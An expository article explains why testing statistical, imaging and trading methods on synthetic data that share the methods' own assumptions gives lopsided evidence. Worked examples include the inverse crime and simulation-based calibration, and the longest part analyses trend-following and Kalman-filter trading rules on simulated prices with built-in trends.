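# Testing Methods and AI Models on Synthetic Data That Match Their Own Assumptions

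## What it means to test a method on data built to suit it

Synthetic data come from a formula, a computer program or a model rather than from measurements of the world. Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers often test methods on them, partly because real data are scarce and partly because whoever wrote the program knows the right answer in advance. A problem arises when the program is built on the same assumptions as the method being tested.

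A trader might write a rule that buys after prices have risen and sells after they have fallen, then try it on simulated prices with a slowly changing drift up or down. The rule makes money because it finds the drift the trader put there, but the test doesn't show whether any real market drifts that way. Similarly, an engineer might hide one odd sentence in several hundred pages of unrelated text and ask a language model to repeat it. A model that succeeds can find a sentence that stands out, but a lawyer may need it to find a clause that looks like all the others in a long contract, which this test doesn't measure.

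The *generator* is the process that produces the synthetic data. A *matched generator* contains the structure that the tested method assumes or exploits, such as the drift in the simulated prices. The *real distribution* is the distribution of the data on which people will eventually use the method. A *mismatch* is any difference between the generator and the real distribution. Every generator has mismatches, and many are harmless. For example, simulated prices with one decimal place too few will hardly change a trader's profits. A mismatch matters here when it changes the method's performance.

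Two better-known faults can also inflate a score. In test-set leakage, the test cases or their answers are in the training data, so a method can score well from memory. In overfitting by repeated trials, a researcher tries many variants on one dataset and keeps the one that scored best by chance. Fresh data from the same source will expose either fault, but when a generator matches the method's assumptions, the score stays just as high on fresh data from that generator.

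Researchers can match test data to their method without intending to. In *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019) remark that a researcher whose algorithm outputs a certain kind of causal graph will be inclined to generate test data from that kind of graph. Of the 91 papers in their survey that reported an evaluation, 74 used synthetic data, and 30 of those used nothing else. Researchers in the field now disagree about this practice.

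### Why a method wins on its own data

Part of the advantage is a theorem. Suppose the data come from a known family of processes, with the symbol $\theta$ as the label of each process, and the generator picks each $\theta$ with a known weight. A procedure $\delta$ takes in data $y$ and gives an answer $\delta(y)$, and a loss $L(\theta,\delta(y))$ measures how bad that answer is. The average loss over everything the generator can produce is

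$$r(\delta)=\int\Big[\int L(\theta,\delta(y))\,\pi(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta\Big]\,m(y)\,dy$$

where $\pi(\theta\mid y)$ is the probability of $\theta$ once $y$ is in hand, and $m(y)$ is how often the generator produces $y$. The part in brackets depends on the procedure only through the single answer it gives to that $y$. So choose, for each $y$ separately, the answer that makes the bracket smallest. No rival can have a smaller bracket at any $y$, and therefore none can have a smaller average.

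A test on data simulated from a method's own assumptions gives the same result whether or not those assumptions hold in the real world. Suppose an unknown quantity varies around zero with variance 1, and measuring it adds noise with variance 1. Under squared error, the best procedure is to halve the measurement, which gives an average loss of 0.5, compared with 1 for using the measurement unchanged. Simulating a million cases would show this two-to-one advantage, but it can be calculated without a simulation. If the real quantities are near 3, halving has an average loss of 2.5 (a squared bias of 2.25 plus a variance of 0.25), while using the measurement unchanged still has a loss of 1. The simulation would still favor halving, because it contains no real quantities.

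Many methods in use only approximate the best procedure for their generator, and even the best procedure loses on some individual datasets, but testing on data from that generator still favours these methods. If the supposedly best procedure loses by more than chance allows, the simulation has revealed a mistake in the algebra or the code.

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of check into a standard procedure in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. It tests Bayesian programs, which start from a prior (a spread of plausible values for an unknown parameter) and use data to narrow it to a posterior. The tester draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a dataset from that value, runs the program on the dataset, and takes, say, 1,023 draws from the resulting posterior, then counts how many fall below the value used to simulate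 the data. Over many repetitions, a correct program gives every count from 0 to 1,023 equally often. If a histogram of the counts has a hump in the middle, the program's posteriors are too wide; if it is high at both ends, they are too narrow. The test needs many repetitions because, on a single dataset, a correct program's posterior can miss the true value by chance, and a faulty program's posterior can cover it by being far too wide.

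Talts and colleagues state that simulation-based calibration tests the computation and does not guarantee that the model is rich enough to capture the truth. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, likewise write that the procedure cannot reveal a gap between the model and the process behind the real data. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, propose a more recent variant that makes the check conditional on the observed data, which brings the simulations closer to the case at hand. This variant still checks the inference and takes the model as given.

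### Passing and failing

A test on matched data is therefore lopsided, and some invented but plausible numbers give the size of the effect. Start from even odds that a method works on real data. Suppose that methods which work pass the matched test 99% of the time, and that methods which do not work pass it 80% of the time, since the generator hands them the structure they need. After a pass, the probability that the method works is

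$$\frac{0.5\times0.99}{0.5\times0.99+0.5\times0.80}\approx 0.55$$

After a failure, the probability is $0.5\times0.01$ divided by $0.5\times0.01+0.5\times0.20$, or about 0.05. A pass therefore raises the probability from 50% to 55%, while a failure lowers it to 5%. A pass multiplies the odds by about 1.24, and a failure divides them by 20.

A test of this kind is a *necessary test*: failing it is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence in its favour. Social scientists who weigh evidence about single historical cases call this a "hoop test". Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, an article in the newsletter *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, contrasts it with a "smoking gun" test, in which finding the evidence strongly supports an explanation but not finding it counts only slightly against it. In Bennett's example, the evidence turns up 20% of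 the time if the explanation is true and 5% of the time if it is false. If the explanation starts with a probability of 40%, finding the evidence raises that to 73%, and not finding it lowers it only to 36%. People who report a success on matched data often write as though it were strong evidence of this second kind.

The result in the example depends mainly on the 80% of methods that fail on real data but would still pass the synthetic test. If only 20% of them could pass, a pass would raise a 50% probability that the method works on real data to 83%. A designer can lower this share by making the generator harder, with more noise, more clutter and more of the complications of the real case. Running the same test again helps much less. Ten independent passes at the original rates would raise the probability to about 89%, but ten runs of one generator are far from independent, because a method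 that exploits the built-in drift will exploit it in every run. Bennett makes the general point that a piece of evidence adds nothing if another piece wholly determines it.

Modrák and colleagues note that the usual versions of simulation-based calibration could never catch a program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. Such a program passes because the tester's planted value is also a draw from the prior, so its rank among the program's draws is uniform. Many researchers thought this limitation was inherent, but Modrák and colleagues removed it by ranking the draws on quantities that involve the data as well as the parameter, above all the likelihood (how probable the parameter value makes the observed data). So even when the goal is only to test code, the value of a pass depends on which wrong programs could also have passed.

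Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it, but it isn't conclusive, because a bug can make a good method fail. If the method still fails after the bug is fixed, there is little reason to expect it to work elsewhere. *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (2020), a tutorial on fitting epidemic models, recommends trying simulated data first for this reason, since a model that cannot be fitted in a controlled setting is unlikely to do better on real data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, apply the same reasoning to an artificial benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a language model's internal activity into separate concepts. The benchmark builds in the assumption the tools rely on, and they describe it as a "controlled lower-bound test".

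### The inverse crime

The oldest name for this problem comes from the field of inverse problems, where the task is to work back from a measured effect to its cause, such as from echoes to the shape of an object or from a blurred picture to the sharp one. A solver for such a problem usually contains a forward model, which computes the effect of a given cause. In their 1992 textbook on scattering, David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term "inverse crime" for making synthetic data with the same model that the solver then uses to invert them. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) quotes their advice that the forward solver used to make the data should have "no connection to the inverse solver".

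*Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes*, a draft textbook chapter on a University of Helsinki course page, works through an example with a blurred signal. The signal $f$ is a list of 64 numbers, and a matrix $A$ blurs it by mixing each number with its neighbours, over a width of 0.04 on either side. The solver multiplies the blurred data by the inverse matrix. If the data come from the same matrix, the result is

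$$A^{-1}(Af)=f$$

and the reconstruction looks perfect. It would look perfect with any invertible matrix in place of $A$, including one that bore no resemblance to the real blur. The chapter then makes the data in another way, with a blur width of 0.041, a finer grid of 1,000 points, and interpolation back to the original 64. The same solver now fails, with no noise in the data at all, because inverting the blur magnifies every small discrepancy. A change of 2.5% in one parameter, together with a change of grid, was enough.

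The usual remedy is to generate the test data with a separate forward model. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of a medical imaging technique that maps electrical conductivity inside the body, calls the same-model test a natural first step. For the next stage, it recommends an independent model, or at the very least a much finer mesh that is not a strict refinement of the solver's own. *AdjointFlow* (2026) applies the idea to a machine-learning solver. For one scattering problem, its training data came from an 8th-order numerical scheme and its test data from 4th- and 6th-order schemes, which are coarser approximations. This tests sensitivity to numerical error, but it can't show whether the physical equation leaves something out, because all the schemes approximate the same equation.

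Measured data can have the same problem. In *Implicit data crimes* (2022), Shimron, Tamir and colleagues studied algorithms that reconstruct magnetic resonance images from incomplete scans. Developers often download finished images from public databases, convert them back into what look like raw measurements, discard most of these and use the algorithm to fill in the rest. But many scanners pad the edges of the raw data with zeros before making the image, so the true measurements sit in the centre, where the usual sampling patterns are densest. With padding to twice the size and a pattern that strongly favours the centre, a nominal sampling rate of 17% actually kept 38% of the true measurements. The padding alone reduced reconstruction error by 26 to 42% across three kinds of algorithm. The error measure could not reveal this because the reference image had gone through the same processing.

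Wirgin defends the inverse crime, up to a point. Suppose a wave bounces off a flat mirror and the solver has to find the mirror's position from the reflected wave. When the data and the solver use identical models, the equations return the true position and infinitely many false ones, spaced half a wavelength apart. This failure on matched data is informative because, if the position is ambiguous even when the model is exactly right, real data at that frequency cannot resolve the ambiguity. The remedy is to measure at a second frequency.

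Wirgin's other argument is weaker. When the data follow a quadratic formula and the solver assumes a linear one, the answer is wrong by an amount that grows with the missing term. He concludes that anyone who wants an accurate answer should not choose unconnected models. But a user of the solver needs to know the size of that error, since nobody can choose the formula that real data follow.

### Known answers and controlled comparisons

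Matched data are still useful. An engineer who knows the exact answer can check each step of a long calculation and find the line where it goes wrong, which is rarely possible with field measurements. A report by CREWES, a seismic imaging research consortium, treats such checks as essential for catching subtle errors in new code. It adds that development in academia never really ends, so people keep testing with synthetic data until they no longer notice how real data differ.

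Known answers also let researchers measure things that can't be measured at all on real data. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have one for their artificial data. They used it to show that one design improved its reconstruction of the data without learning the true concepts.

Another case is the controlled comparison, in which a researcher changes one factor and holds everything else fixed. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) asks whether its experiments commit the inverse crime, since one process made both the training and the test images. It defends them on the grounds that they were meant to compare loss functions, the error measures that a network learns to reduce. A different generator might lower every score, but the order of the loss functions should hold. This is a claim of *rank transfer*, meaning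 that synthetic data put the candidates in the same order as real data. It is weaker than a claim of *score transfer*, meaning that the scores themselves are close. The paper reports that the order held when the test data came from blurs of different widths, which is some evidence for rank transfer, though it comes from varying one parameter of one generator.

Rankings from one test can fail to carry over to another. In *Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments*, Yu, Fennel and colleagues (2019) tested a system that uses observations to correct an ocean model of the Gulf of Mexico. In such a test, one simulation stands in for the true ocean and supplies artificial observations to the forecasting model. They ran the test once with a "truth" from the forecasting model itself and once with a "truth" from a different ocean model. Satellite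 observations of the sea surface reduced the forecast errors as follows.

| Quantity | Same model made the "truth" | Different model made the "truth" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 45% | 29% |
| Salinity | 21% | 11% |
| Current velocity | 46% | 25% |

The choice of model used as the truth also changed how the instruments compared. With a different model as the truth, adding measurements from below the surface raised the reduction in salinity error from 11% to as much as 23%. With the same model as the truth, the extra measurements added much less, because surface data alone had already corrected most of the deeper water. An agency that relied on the same-model test would spend too little on subsurface instruments. The same-model test had also passed a standard check of realism. Its errors in sea surface height grew by 0.040 cm a day, while the differences between the forecasting model and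 real satellite observations grew by 0.042 cm a day.

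## Trend-following rules on simulated prices with a built-in trend

Technical analysis is the practice of forecasting the price of a share, currency or commodity from its own past prices and trading volumes. Its simplest tool is the moving average, a running mean of past prices or past returns (daily percentage changes in price). A simple moving average gives equal weight to every day in a fixed window, such as the last 50 days. An exponential moving average covers the whole past but gives each day a fixed percentage less weight than the day after it.

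A trend-following rule buys after prices have risen and sells after they have fallen, on the assumption that they will keep moving in the same direction. Selling includes short selling, which is selling borrowed shares and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has dropped. A mean-reversion rule does the opposite, on the assumption that a price that has moved away from its usual level will return to it. Either rule can work only if past prices carry some information about future ones, and in a simulation the person who writes the generator decides whether they do.

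### A generator with one day's memory

The smallest generator with a trend makes today's return depend on yesterday's:

$$r_t=\phi\,r_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the return on day $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise, and $\phi$ is a number between −1 and 1. If $\phi$ is positive, a rise makes another rise slightly more likely. If it is negative, a rise makes a fall more likely. The simplest trend-following rule holds one unit of money in the asset after a rise and is short one unit after a fall. Its gain on day $t$ is today's return multiplied by the sign of yesterday's:

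$$\operatorname{sign}(r_{t-1})\,r_t=\phi\,|r_{t-1}|+\operatorname{sign}(r_{t-1})\,\varepsilon_t$$

The last term averages zero, because today's noise has nothing to do with yesterday's return. What remains is $\phi$ times the average size of a daily return. For normally distributed returns with standard deviation $\sigma$, that average size is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$, so

$$\text{mean daily gain}=\phi\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$$

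If $\sigma$ is 1% a day and $\phi$ is +0.1, the rule gains about 0.08% a day, or 20% over a year of 252 trading days. The gains have a standard deviation of almost exactly 1% a day, since the rule changes only the sign of each return. Traders usually judge a rule by its Sharpe ratio, the mean gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. This rule's annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.27, even though the trend is weak: yesterday's return accounts for 1% of the variance of today's, and the rule picks the right direction on 53% of days.

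If $\phi$ is −0.1 instead, the calculation is the same except for the sign. The trend-following rule loses 0.08% a day, and the opposite rule, which sells after a rise and buys after a fall, has the Sharpe ratio of 1.27. If $\phi$ is 0, neither rule earns anything on average. So the choice of generator determines which rule does better, and the person who chose it could have calculated the result by hand.

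Baviera, Pasquini and colleagues, in *Moving Averages and Markets Inefficiency*, use one formula to generate both trending and mean-reverting prices. The next price depends on the gap between the current price and an exponential moving average of earlier prices. A positive coefficient on the gap pushes the price further from its average, and a negative one pulls it back. They found a positive coefficient for daily stock indices and a negative one for exchange-rate quotes about 20 seconds apart, so someone designing a simulation cannot safely assume even the sign.

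Simulated prices can just as easily have mean reversion built in. Carr and López de Prado (2014), in *Determining Optimal Trading Rules without Backtesting*, look for the best points to take a profit or cut a loss when prices keep returning to a fixed level. They want to avoid overfitting to a single price history, and simulating many histories does remove that danger. But the resulting rule is the best one for prices that revert in the assumed way, and a trader still needs a reason to think that real prices do.

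### The trend and the rule need the same time scale

A generator can contain a trend that a trend-following rule cannot exploit. Sepp and Lucic (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Trend-Following Systems*, study rules that set each position's size in proportion to an exponential moving average of past returns. They derive the rules' expected performance for several generators and check the formulas on 1,000 simulated price paths of 50 years each.

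For the one-day generator with $\phi$ at +0.05, the formula gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.60 if the average spans a week and 0.10 if it spans a year. The longer average does worse because it mixes the one informative return with hundreds of uninformative ones. With $\phi$ at −0.05, both ratios are negative. On noise without drift, an average of any length earns nothing.

Sepp and Lucic also test a slower rule, which subtracts a 20-day average from a 250-day one. On the one-day generator, its simulated Sharpe ratio was 0.000 with $\phi$ at +0.05 and 0.002 with $\phi$ at −0.05. The latest return contains almost all the information in this generator, but the rule gives that return equal weight in both averages, so the subtraction removes it. The same rule reached 0.67 on a generator with long memory, where even returns months apart lean slightly in the same direction. Adding a tendency for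 prices to reverse from one day to the next lowered the ratio only to 0.64.

A researcher who reports success on "simulated prices with a trend" therefore omits important details. The last of these generators contains both a slow trend and a daily reversal, and trend-following is profitable on it only for some lengths of the moving average.

### A trend that nobody can see

The one-day generator also makes forecasting too easy, since a trader who knows $\phi$ can calculate today's expected return directly from yesterday's price. *Breaking the Trend* (2025) makes a similar objection to generators that model returns directly, and prefers one with a hidden trend, which a trader can estimate only with error.

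Grebenkov and Serror (2013), in *Following a Trend with an Exponential Moving Average*, analyse a generator of this kind. Each daily return is the sum of fresh noise and the current trend. Every day the trend loses a small fraction $a$ of its size and receives a random push up or down, so it wanders but keeps drifting back to zero. The trader takes positions in proportion to an exponential average in which the newest return has weight $b$. In slightly changed notation, and with the noise scaled to have variance 1, the mean daily gain is

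$$\gamma\,\rho\,\frac{1-a}{1-(1-a)(1-b)}$$

where $\rho$ is the variance of the trend divided by the variance of the noise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the positions. Every factor is positive. Whatever length of average the trader picks, the rule makes money on average before costs, because the generator has no setting at which following the trend is the wrong thing to do. With a trend variance only 1% of the noise variance, and with $a$ and $b$ both at 0.01, the formulas give an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.8.

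Trend-following also produces many small losses and a few large gains. Grebenkov and Serror attribute this pattern largely to the rule and only weakly to the details of price movements, so seeing it in a trading record does not show that the rule has found real trends. Sepp and Lucic show that gains and losses added up over several days are skewed the same way even when the prices are pure noise.

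### Why the best estimate is a moving average

Bel Hadj Ayed, Loeper and Abergel (2016), in *Robustness of Mathematical Models and Technical Analysis Strategies*, use a continuous-time version of the hidden trend to ask what happens when a trader gets the generator's settings wrong. The price $S_t$ and its trend $\mu_t$ follow

$$\frac{dS_t}{S_t}=\mu_t\,dt+\sigma_S\,dW^S_t,\qquad d\mu_t=-\lambda\mu_t\,dt+\sigma_\mu\,dW^\mu_t$$

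The two $W$ terms are independent sources of noise. The price volatility $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the noise in a year's return, and the trend volatility $\sigma_\mu$ sets the size of the random pushes to the trend. The reversion speed $\lambda$ sets how fast the trend returns to zero. A trend halves in about eight months when $\lambda = 1$ and in about two months when $\lambda = 4$.

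The trader sees only the price. The best estimate of the trend, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The filter starts from its current estimate $\hat\mu_t$ and lets it decay at the same rate as the trend itself. It then compares the actual return with the return it expected and moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the surprise:

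$$d\hat\mu_t=-\lambda\hat\mu_t\,dt+\lambda(\beta-1)\Big(\frac{dS_t}{S_t}-\hat\mu_t\,dt\Big),\qquad \beta=\sqrt{1+\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\lambda^2\sigma_S^2}}$$

The fraction is constant because, after a long enough run of prices, the uncertainty about the trend settles at a constant level. Collecting the two terms in $\hat\mu_t$ gives

$$d\hat\mu_t=-\lambda\beta\,\hat\mu_t\,dt+\lambda(\beta-1)\frac{dS_t}{S_t}$$

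A return from $u$ years ago therefore enters today's estimate with weight $\lambda(\beta-1)e^{-\lambda\beta u}$. An exponential moving average of length $\tau$ also has exponentially decaying weights, $\frac{1}{\tau}e^{-u/\tau}$, but these add up to 1, whereas the filter's weights add up to $(\beta-1)/\beta$. So the filter is an exponential moving average of length $\tau^*=1/(\lambda\beta)$, multiplied by the scale $m^*=(\beta-1)/\beta$.

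The scale is always less than 1, because the filter discounts the part of any recent rise that is noise. Suppose the price volatility is 30%. With reversion speed 1 and trend volatility 90%, the best average has a length of about 80 trading days, and the filter keeps 68% of it. With speed 4 and trend volatility 10%, the best length is similar, at about 63 days, but the filter keeps only 0.35% of the average.

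This result gives a popular trading tool a theoretical basis. It is a special case of the previous section's theorem about matched data, so its guarantee holds only for prices from this generator.

### What a wrongly set filter costs

After estimating the trend, the trader has to decide how much to invest. Bel Hadj Ayed and colleagues assume that the trader wants to maximize the long-run growth rate of the logarithm of wealth. This measure accounts for compounding: a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% averages zero, but leaves the trader with only 75% of the original money. If a fraction $\omega$ of wealth is in the asset, log wealth grows on average at the rate $\omega\mu-\frac12\omega^2\sigma_S^2$. The second term is the loss from compounding, which grows with the square of the position. The best fraction is $\mu/\sigma_S^2$, and the trader uses the estimated trend in place of the true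 trend $\mu$.

Now suppose the trader doesn't know the generator's settings, and uses an average of some length $\tau$ with some scale $m$. Let $R$ be the signal-to-noise ratio, which here is the long-run variance of the trend divided by the variance of the price noise:

$$R=\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{2\lambda\sigma_S^2}$$

Bel Hadj Ayed and colleagues derive the long-run growth rate of log wealth, which rearranges to

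$$g=\frac{m(2-m)\,R}{2(1+\lambda\tau)}-\frac{m^2}{4\tau}$$

The first term is what the rule earns from the trend, minus the compounding loss on the part of its positions that follows the trend. It shrinks when the average is slow compared with the trend, because the trend has faded by the time the average picks it up. The second term is the compounding loss on the part that follows noise. It doesn't depend on the trend, so the trader incurs it even if there isn't one.

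For a filter with the right length and scale, the growth rate is

$$g^*=\tfrac12\Big(R+\lambda-\sqrt{\lambda(\lambda+2R)}\Big)$$

Bel Hadj Ayed, Loeper and colleagues (2015), in *Performance Analysis of the Optimal Strategy under Partial Information*, had already derived this formula for a trader who knows the settings but cannot see the trend. They also showed that a trader who could see the trend would have a growth rate of $R/2$. This rate is always above $g^*$, and the difference is the growth lost by having to estimate the trend.

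Some numbers show how much depends on the generator. Keep the price volatility at 30%, and take a one-year average with $m=1$, so that the trader trusts the average completely. With speed 1 and trend volatility 90%, $R$ is 4.5 and

$$g=\frac{4.5}{2\times2}-\frac14=+0.875$$

At this rate wealth typically multiplies by 2.4 every year. A well-set filter would do better still, with 1.169. With speed 4 and trend volatility 10%, $R$ is only 0.014 and

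$$g=\frac{0.014}{2\times5}-\frac14\approx-0.249$$

which is a typical loss of 22% of wealth a year. A well-set filter would have a growth rate of almost exactly zero, because it would hardly invest at all.

In the successful case, the built-in trend has a standard deviation of 64% a year, more than twice the price volatility. The 2016 paper considers only signal-to-noise ratios below 1 when it works out the best filter lengths. Within that range, the one-year filter with $m=1$ loses money at every reversion speed of 1 or more. It breaks even at speed 1 when $R$ is 1, which corresponds to a trend volatility of 42.4%.

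The growth formula also shows when a rule of this kind can make money at all. For $m$ below 2, multiplying out the condition $g>0$ gives

$$\tau\,\big[\,2(2-m)R-m\lambda\,\big]>m$$

No length $\tau$ can satisfy this unless the bracket is positive, which requires

$$\frac{R}{\lambda}>\frac{m}{2(2-m)}$$

If that holds, the average must also be longer than $m$ divided by the bracket. With $m=1$, $R/\lambda$ must exceed one half, which is equivalent to the trend volatility exceeding the reversion speed times the price volatility. If the price volatility is 30%, the trend volatility must be above 30% at speed 1 and above 120% at speed 4.

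The paper prints a different threshold, $2m/(2-m)$, which is four times as high and does not follow from its own growth formula. With $m=1$, it requires $R/\lambda$ to be above 2. But if $R$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, a two-year average still has a positive growth rate of $\frac16-\frac18$, or about 0.04. The paper's minimum length is correct.

### The optimal rule against a moving-average crossing

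Traders have to estimate the filter's settings from prices and may get them wrong. In *Forecasting trends with asset prices* (2015), the same three researchers had found the signal so weak that a badly set filter is very likely. So in the 2016 paper they compare the filter with a cruder rule that many technical traders use, which compares a 5-day average with a 252-day average. The rule invests all of the trader's wealth in the asset when the 5-day average is higher and goes short by the same amount when it is lower, regardless of how strong the trend is.

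They calculated the growth of both rules for reversion speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a range of trend volatilities. The one-year filter with $m=1$ did better than the crossing rule when the trend was strong and slow, but lost more when it was weak and fast. They concluded that the crossing rule is more robust. The first, second and fourth columns of growth rates below follow from the paper's formulas, with a price volatility of 30% and no trading costs. The third column, added here, is for the same one-year filter with smaller positions.

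| Reversion speed and trend volatility | Well-set filter | One-year filter, m = 1 | One-year filter, m = 0.424 | Crossing of 5 and 252 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 90% | +1.169 | +0.875 | +0.707 | +0.311 |
| 1 and 42.4% | +0.134 | 0.000 | +0.122 | +0.075 |
| 4 and 10% | 0.000 | −0.249 | −0.044 | −0.044 |

The crossing rule achieves less than half the growth of the rule derived from the theory in the first row, but loses only about a fifth as much in the last. A rule that ignores most of the theory can therefore lose less than one derived from it when the theory's settings are wrong.

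The reason is mostly the size of the positions. The crossing rule's position, long or short, always equals the trader's wealth. When there is no trend, the rule loses only the compounding term, $\frac12\times0.3^2$, or 0.045 a year. The one-year filter with $m=1$ doesn't limit position size. On prices without a trend, its positions have a standard deviation of about 2.4 times the trader's wealth, so the trader borrows heavily to bet on noise. The loss grows with the square of the position, so it comes to 0.25 a year, between five and six times the crossing rule's loss.

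The added column uses 0.424, the value at which the filter's average squared position on prices without a trend equals the crossing rule's. The smaller positions remove the filter's disadvantage in the last row, and it still beats the crossing rule in the other two. Part of its lead in the first row comes from borrowing, because a strong trend increases its positions again. The filter achieves these results with a window that is still a year long, far from the best length in both the first and last rows, so the window was a smaller mistake than the scale. Setting $m=1$ is wrong for every generator in this family, because the Kalman filter's own scale is always below 1.

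A second comparison in the paper avoids that problem. The trader uses a proper Kalman filter, set for reversion speed 1 and trend volatility 90%, whatever the true values are. The price volatility also changes over time, following Steven Heston's model, which economists often use for this purpose. Bel Hadj Ayed and colleagues tried true reversion speeds of 1 and 2 and varied the trend volatility. For each combination of settings, they simulated 10,000 price paths, each 50 years long, with daily trading.

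The crossing rule's performance again changed less than the filter's from one trend setting to another. The constant-volatility formulas suggest how large the difference can be. If the true trend volatility is 10% and the speed is 1, the filter set for 90% has a growth rate of about −0.35 a year, compared with −0.04 for the crossing rule. A filter set for strong trends responds to a chance run of gains as if it were a strong trend, and invests accordingly.

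The crossing rule's results also varied less than the filter's, even when the filter's settings were correct. This again follows largely from the positions the two rules take. In the strong-trend case, the 2015 formula for the variance of the correctly set filter gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 for one year's log growth, compared with a mean of 1.17. A trader who wants less variable results could hold a fraction of the filter's position, but the comparison doesn't include that option.

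The second test is less independent of the first than its changing volatility suggests. With the chosen settings, volatility stays between about 28% and 32% most of the time. The correlation between price falls and rises in volatility has a realistic sign, but it has little effect because volatility moves so little. More importantly, every simulated path still contains a hidden trend that reverts to zero, with only its strength and speed varying. The test therefore shows how the two rules perform with wrong settings within one family of generators, but not how they would perform on prices from outside that family, such as prices that tend to reverse.

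### Borrowing and trading costs

A similar problem affects comparisons with buying and holding the asset. Lorig, Zhou and Zou (2019), in *A Mathematical Analysis of Technical Analysis*, derive the best exponential-moving-average rule for prices with a hidden trend that reverts to a positive level. They then test the rule on 10,000 simulations from the same price model. Over two years it returned 17.4% on average, compared with 8.9% for buying and holding.

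Most of the rule's advantage came from the generator's positive average drift and from borrowing to exploit it. The rule's average position was about 1.8 times the trader's wealth, and a constant position of that size, held regardless of the trend, would have returned about 16% on the same generator. Lorig and colleagues report that buying and holding had a slightly higher Sharpe ratio than the rule, a measure that borrowing doesn't improve.

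They also added trading costs, which real traders face but the theory assumes are zero. The rule adjusts its position every day, so it incurs these costs often. With a cost of 0.1% on each purchase or sale, the two-year return fell from 17.4% to 13.5%. At 0.5% it was −1.4%, and at 1% it was −17.3%, even though the simulated prices had exactly the trend the rule was built for.

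## How much market data it takes to find out whether the trend is real

Only market data can show whether real prices have the trends that these simulations assumed, and several decades of data may not be enough.

The one-day generator, in which today's return is $\phi$ times yesterday's plus noise, makes this easy to calculate. A trader can estimate $\phi$ from $T$ days of prices by regressing each day's return on the return of the day before. Even if the true value is zero, the estimate will miss it by chance, with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. By the usual convention, an estimate differs detectably from zero if it is two standard errors away. For $\phi=0.02$ that requires

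$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{T}}=0.02,\qquad T=10{,}000$$

or about 40 years of trading days. The same calculation for other values gives the following.

| $\phi$ | Annual Sharpe ratio before costs | Years of data, estimating $\phi$ | Years of data, watching the rule's profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.27 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 40 | 62 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 159 | 249 |

The last column shows how long a trader running the simplest rule would wait for its average profit to reach two standard errors. This takes over 50% longer than estimating $\phi$ because the rule uses only the sign of yesterday's return.

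Even these figures are optimistic. If $\phi$ is 0.02, a trader with 40 years of data has only a 50% chance of detecting the trend, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the two-standard-error line as above it. An 80% chance takes about 80 years of data. The gain from trading on the trend is also small. Because the rule reverses its position on about half of all days, a cost of 0.016% on each purchase or sale would cancel the whole gain if daily volatility is 1%.

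Recording prices more often doesn't make a slow trend easier to estimate. *Forecasting trends with asset prices* gives the example of a trend that never changes, for which the best estimate is the average return so far. The standard error of that estimate is the annual volatility divided by the square root of the number of years, however often the trader records the price. With volatility of 30%, an estimated trend of 1% a year becomes statistically significant only after about 3,500 years, and a trend of 10% a year after about 35 years.

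### Learning the settings of a hidden trend

With the hidden-trend generator, a trader needs to know whether the trend exists, how fast it returns to zero, and how strongly it varies.

The first of these can be quick to establish if the trend is strong. Suppose the trader knows the settings and holds the best position, $\hat\mu_t/\sigma_S^2$. The evidence for the trend model over pure noise is then

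$$\ln\frac{p(\text{prices}\mid\text{trend})}{p(\text{prices}\mid\text{noise})}=\int\frac{\hat\mu_t}{\sigma_S^2}\,\frac{dS_t}{S_t}-\frac12\int\frac{\hat\mu_t^2}{\sigma_S^2}\,dt$$

and the right-hand side is also the logarithm of the trader's wealth, for a starting wealth of 1. Money and evidence therefore grow at the same rate, $g^*$. With reversion speed 1 and trend volatility 90%, $g^*$ is 1.169, and the evidence typically reaches 20 to 1 in about two and a half years. With trend volatility 42.4%, it takes about 22 years. With speed 4 and trend volatility 10%, it takes about 250,000 years. A trend that would pay well is one that prices soon reveal, and a trend that could have escaped notice for decades would hardly pay at all.

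The settings themselves take much longer to learn. *Forecasting trends with asset prices* calculates the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have, for daily prices with volatility of 30%. Even in the most favourable case it considers, with a reversion speed of 1 and trend volatility of 90%, the trader needs more than 29 years of prices to estimate the reversion speed with a standard error of 0.5, half its true value. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 742 years of prices. A trend at this speed halves in about eight months, so 30 years of prices contain only a few dozen separate trends for estimating how long they last.

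These figures assume that the generator is exactly right. Real returns have heavy tails, so very large moves are much more common than under a normal distribution. The Kalman filter adjusts its estimate in proportion to each forecast error, so a single crash can shift it as much as months of ordinary trading. Volatility also changes over time, which makes the simpler estimate of $\phi$ less precise too. If daily volatility is 0.5% in half of all years and 1.5% in the rest, the turbulent years dominate the regression, and the data required rises from 40 years to about 65. A trader who gives turbulent days less weight can recover some of the lost precision.

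Changing regimes are a deeper problem, because a longer history helps only if the old prices came from the same process as the new ones. Over 30 years, trading costs, regulations and the kinds of investors in a market all change. An estimate from the whole period may average several processes, none of which is operating now.

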